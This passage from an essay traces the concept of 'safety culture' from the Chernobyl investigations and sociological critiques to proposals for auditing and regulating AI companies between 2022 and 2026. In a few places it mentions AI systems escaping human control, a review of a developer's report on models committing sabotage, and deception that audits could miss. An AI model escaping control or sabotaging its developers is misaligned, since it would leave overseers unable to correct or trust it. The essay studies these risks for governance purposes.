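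Steinberg's commission supplied the best evidence for Dyatlov's view. It described how a reactor could reach a dangerous state without anyone breaking a rule. In its example, the reactor is running at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods when a grid fault makes the automatic system cut power to between 200 and 300 MW(th). About an hour later, xenon build-up could bring the margin below 15 rods, and any attempt to shut down might then repeat the disaster. The commission also pointed out that, less than a month and a half after the accident, the authorities had announced the main improvements to the remaining reactors, including keeping the rods partly inside the core. It thought these measures were hard to reconcile with an official version that blamed only the staff.

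INSAG replied that the crew had not followed the rules, because they had let the margin fall below the limit and abandoned the planned conditions for the test. The commission criticized the designers but agreed with INSAG about the margin. It found that on the morning of 25 April the crew had kept the reactor running for more than six hours with a recorded margin below 15, when they should have shut it down, and it assumed they had done so deliberately. It added that the computer was leaving 12 rods out of its calculation at the time, and that this earlier breach played no part in the accident.

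Dyatlov was right that the design made the explosion possible, and probably right that people who followed every rule could eventually have set one off. But he went too far in blaming the design alone. If the crew had kept the margin the rules required, the scram on 26 April would probably not have increased reactivity as it did, so their breach was one of the causes. How much blame they deserve is a separate question, because the people who understood the danger had not told them about it.

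### The sociologists' objection

Silbey objected to the term itself. She noticed that people who write about safety culture hardly ever mention power, conflicting interests or inequality, and that they assume managers and workers want the same thing. She argued that junior staff often know about a danger but cannot get their superiors to believe them. Talk of a shared culture hides this, and when something goes wrong it draws attention to people's attitudes and away from the system's design and the decisions of those who run it.

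This criticism partly applies to INSAG-4. INSAG wrote that the highest level of safety depends on everyone being dedicated to a common goal, and said little about what happens when their interests differ. But it said that safety culture starts with senior management, and it asked whether junior staff could take their concerns straight to the plant manager. In 1992 INSAG used the term to criticize ministries and designers, the powerful people Silbey thought such talk protects.

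One of Silbey's examples shows that the term can be used to blame managers as well as workers. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company named tired workers as one of the root causes. An independent panel, whose report contains the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times, blamed the tiredness on managers who relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people.

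Her objection is stronger against "deficient safety culture" as an explanation. Once INSAG had applied the phrase to everyone from the control room to the ministries, it no longer distinguished one cause from another. The specific findings explain more. The regulator had belonged to the ministry it supervised, the designers wanted to save fuel, and nobody acted on a warning from Ignalina.

Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) cited Silbey in warning that researchers who narrow "culture" to "safety culture" may lose the rigour that makes the concept useful, and they recommended returning to the sociological and anthropological understanding of culture. Le Coze (2019), in *How safety culture can make us think*, treated the dispute over the term as part of its history. He described a first wave of debate, from about 1990 to the mid-2000s, that separated functionalist from interpretive views. Broadly,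 a functionalist treats culture as something an organisation has and its managers can improve, while an interpretive researcher studies how people at work make sense of what they do. INSAG was firmly on the functionalist side, since its 143 questions make sense only if a plant can examine and improve its own culture.

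## How the term entered discussion of AI companies, 2022 to 2026

### From accident research to AI

Some writers on AI took the term "safety culture" from engineers who study accidents in automated systems, and mostly used it to argue against blaming operators. Others drew on the IAEA's later definitions and wanted something that a regulator or auditor could check.

By then, investigators had already accused one company developing AI of having a poor safety culture. In March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver, who was there to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone, and most press coverage focused on her. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her conduct as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks badly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little about the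 complacency that sets in when a car drives itself. It called these failings "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The Board criticised both the driver and the company in a single report, whereas INSAG took six years to extend its criticism from the Chernobyl crew to the organisations behind them.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) retold the Uber case while applying seven lessons from the American engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the machine, its users and the institutions around them. On this view, nobody can show that an AI system is safe by testing the model alone. Dobbe considered the most crucial lesson to be that "blame is the enemy of safety". Another is that operators' errors are a product of the environment they work in.

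He turned to Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, for a remedy. Dekker describes a "just culture" in which people feel safe reporting problems to someone who can fix them. His method is mostly about fair procedure. An organisation decides in advance how it will judge risky acts, keeps that process separate from performance reviews and allows appeals. It also settles who takes part and who chooses them, so that managers cannot impose the result.

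Dobbe cites neither INSAG nor the IAEA, but his position on blame is much closer to INSAG's in 1991 than to INSAG-1's. He also gives the example of Boeing. Although aviation is known for its safety culture, the company bypassed checks on how new engines would affect the 737 MAX because of pressure from competitors, and two of the aircraft crashed. This should worry anyone who hopes to borrow a safety culture from another industry.

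### The IAEA's definition

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of high-risk AI should have to prove to a regulator that their work keeps certain risks below set limits. Its illustrative limit for the risk of AI systems escaping human control was 1 in 100,000. Most of the proof would be technical, such as tests of a model's behaviour and evidence about its inner workings. The rest would concern the organisation, including its information security, emergency plans and safety culture.

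Wasil and colleagues took their definition of safety culture from a 2016 IAEA handbook on self-assessment. It closely follows INSAG's 1991 wording, but it adds behaviour to characteristics and attitudes, and it refers to "protection and safety issues" in general rather than to nuclear plants, so it can be applied to an AI company unchanged. It still requires an organisation to give each issue the attention its significance warrants, which is much harder when nobody can say how significant an issue is. Wasil and colleagues noted that American reactor designers must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Engineers can calculate that frequency from what they know about pumps, valves and pipes, but there was no comparable way to calculate the chance that an AI system would escape control.

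The proposal borrowed the IAEA's methods as well as its definition. The Agency's visiting experts watch how a plant operates, read its documents, interview and survey its staff, and examine its record of decisions. Under the proposal, an AI developer could offer similar evidence about itself or score high enough in an independent assessment. The second option departs from INSAG's open-ended questions of 1991, because a pass mark would give companies a reason to prepare the right answers.

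By 2025, safety culture was becoming a standard part of proposals for governing AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of ideas for a treaty, lists it among the things auditors can assess, along with procedures for handling risks and emergencies. Its sources for the concept are an IAEA web page and David Manheim's 2023 paper on building a culture of safety for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys what researchers have tried to learn from nuclear power, and describes the need for strong safety culture and risk management inside companies as part of a central lesson.

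Jan Leike used the term to criticize OpenAI after resigning from the company in May 2024. He had jointly led its team for controlling future AI systems more capable than people. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked Leike for his contribution to the company's safety culture and agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

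Leike complained about what managers chose to fund, whereas INSAG-1 had used "safety culture" mostly for how well operators understood and followed procedures. His complaint is closer to INSAG-1's lesson about balancing performance pressure against safety. As evidence about OpenAI, his statement is limited because, like most resignation statements, it gives one side of a dispute. But Leike was in a good position to know what his team had asked for and what it got.

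### What companies promise in writing

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses the term "risk culture". Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that sign its safety chapter commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. Signs of such a culture, according to the code, include leaders who set the tone and staff who can challenge decisions about risk, which are similar to signs INSAG described in 1991.

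*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 AI companies' documents on how they will manage severe risks, and its results suggest that the companies had written little about risk culture. Under that heading, it rates the documents on leaders' commitment, risk culture in a narrower sense, and whether staff can speak up. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on the narrower measure. Companies did better on leadership, though mostly through general statements of concern. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent on leadership, having noted little more than that its framework complements Google's existing practices. Scores for speaking up varied widely, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 arguably made the strongest commitments.

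These scores are based on documents, which may omit some of a company's good habits or describe habits it does not have. xAI received one of the better marks, 50 per cent on the narrower measure, partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Anthropic received the same mark for compulsory training in information security. Either practice could be worthwhile, but neither shows what happens when an engineer wants to delay a release.

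### What auditors would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) gives the most detailed plan for examining AI companies from the inside. It proposes that independent auditors assess companies that build "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would examine each company's models and systems, its computing hardware and how it uses that hardware, and its governance, which includes how it makes decisions, who is responsible for what, and its safety and security culture.

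Culture matters here mostly because it helps auditors judge how far they can trust the rest of the evidence. Auditors rely heavily on documents that the company supplies, so they need to know who wrote them and what those people stood to gain. If staff mention in interviews that one department cuts corners, the auditors also know to check there for missing technical safeguards.

Little of this was happening when they wrote. Outside assessors mostly tested what models could do, and most had no more access than an ordinary user. They seldom looked at safety culture. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of audit, with more access and more confidence at each level:

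| Level of assurance | What auditors would see of the organisation | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Written statements, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Decision records, past incidents, interviews across several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
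| 3, high | Any process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Everything, with several independent teams, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers | Completely new methods of evasion |

A safety culture assessment covering the whole company first appears at level 3, which they thought might be possible by early 2027 if investment began soon. For the near term, they recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 for the most advanced companies. Auditors at level 2 would still learn a good deal about culture, because they would compare written policy with what staff said about how decisions were really made.

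They would monitor the behaviour of AI systems continuously but repeat the deeper assessment of culture only once or twice a year, since culture changes slowly. That assessment schedule seems reasonable for habits built up over years, like the overconfidence INSAG described at Chernobyl. It may be too infrequent for a company rushing to release a product, where a few weeks of pressure could change which objections people bother to raise.

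INSAG-1 had also called for auditors from outside the plant, but mainly to prevent the complacency that comes with routine. It assumed the organisation was honest but had grown careless, whereas the higher levels of the 2026 plan are for a company that might be hiding something. INSAG would have benefited from the same suspicion in Vienna, where it had written statements and interviews with selected experts, roughly the information a level 1 auditor would have. It missed the fault in the control rods because people who knew about it kept quiet.

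The two also treat the organisation under review differently. Soviet experts stayed in Vienna to help while INSAG drafted its report. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors, but they want safeguards to stop it from influencing the conclusions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues counted that review among the first audits at level 1.

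### Does the nuclear idea fit?

The main objection to borrowing the concept is that AI companies lack many of the safeguards that accompany it in the nuclear industry. A nuclear plant has a licence, an analysis of possible accidents and procedures reviewed by someone other than the operator. INSAG-1 presented safety culture as a supplement to such procedures. An AI company may write its own safety rules and revise them between models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists further differences that other researchers have raised, including the opacity of AI systems, technology companies' control over them and the possible ambiguity of their safety goals.

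The ambiguity of goals is probably the most serious of these. Everyone at a nuclear plant agrees that the core must not melt, but people who want AI companies to have a safety culture disagree about what it should prevent. Wasil and colleagues listed human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats such scenarios as speculative and as a distraction from harms that AI systems already do, especially to marginalised people. Both groups could accept the IAEA's definition word for word and still give "the attention warranted" to different things.

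People inside an AI company also get less practice at safety and have less at stake than operators at a nuclear plant, who work a short walk from the reactor and have drills and checklists to remind them of what could go wrong. The worst harms from AI would mostly fall on people outside the company. They would be rare or still in the future, and checklists are poor guides to accidents that nobody has seen yet.

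Chernobyl offers an answer to the complaint about unsettled procedures. Its operating rules required the crew to block a trip that INSAG had thought would have saved the reactor, did not prohibit sustained running below 700 MW(th), and did not warn that a scram could add reactivity. Staff needed to notice that the rules did not cover their situation and stop, which is the habit INSAG recommended in 1991. This supports applying to AI companies the 1991 idea, which includes a questioning attitude and demands on governments and managers. The 1986 idea mostly meant following procedure with understanding, so it depends much more on having good procedures.

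*Affirmative safety* deals with the objection differently, by proposing to create some of the missing system. A regulator would set the limits, and developers would have to show that they met them. Safety culture would be only one part of their case, which is a sensible role for it. However, the plan cannot work until someone finds a convincing way to measure the risks, and a good culture score would be a poor substitute for that.

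Kroll and colleagues also argue that software is similar enough to older technologies for its developers to learn from them. Their example is site reliability engineering, the discipline that large internet companies use to keep their services running. Its main tool is an "error budget", the amount of failure a company decides in advance to accept. If a service must be available 99.9 per cent of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the engineers have used up the budget, they can hold back new features until the service is stable again. Managers can usually overrule them, but the consequences include a written review of what happened.

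The example shows that a software company can give safety-minded staff real power to delay a launch. But an internet company quickly loses money and customers during an outage, so it has its own reasons to respect the budget. The discipline also accepts some failure as normal, which would be unacceptable if the failures were catastrophic. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge both limits and argue that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, regulation or some other outside pressure is needed.

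### Can a company install a culture?

Kroll and colleagues are also the strongest critics of how people use the concept. Following Silbey, they warn against treating culture like an operating system that engineers can install. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to overrule a senior one, but the junior employee's decision will stand only if the organisation has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in cold weather, but the launch went ahead.

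Particular remedies have the same problem. Companies can appoint someone to criticise their plans, but experiments on group decisions have found that an official devil's advocate has little effect when the dissent is not genuine or the others see it as a formality. Companies can also document every dataset and model without the documents influencing any decision. Kroll and colleagues still recommend appointed critics, good records and exercises in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why, but they expect these practices to help only where people have the information, protection and authority to act on what they find.

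The warning applies most strongly to scoring published promises and to any culture score that a company must reach to get approval. It applies less to the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, because those auditors would examine actual decisions and ask staff how they were made. A company could still learn to perform for its auditors, but faking several years of decision records is harder than writing a policy.

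Kroll and colleagues draw on Chernobyl several times without citing INSAG or the IAEA. They are right that the operators took much of the blame, but wrong that investigators found no departure from procedure by the operators. INSAG-7 rejected many of INSAG-1's charges against the crew, but it confirmed that they had let the reactivity margin fall below the permitted limit.

Their most distinctive point about AI companies is that leading researchers are scarce, so they can choose an employer they believe is serious about safety. Some do move for that reason. Leike resigned from OpenAI and joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. The threat of losing such people gives a company a reason to listen to them, but when they do leave, it loses some of the employees most likely to object the next time.
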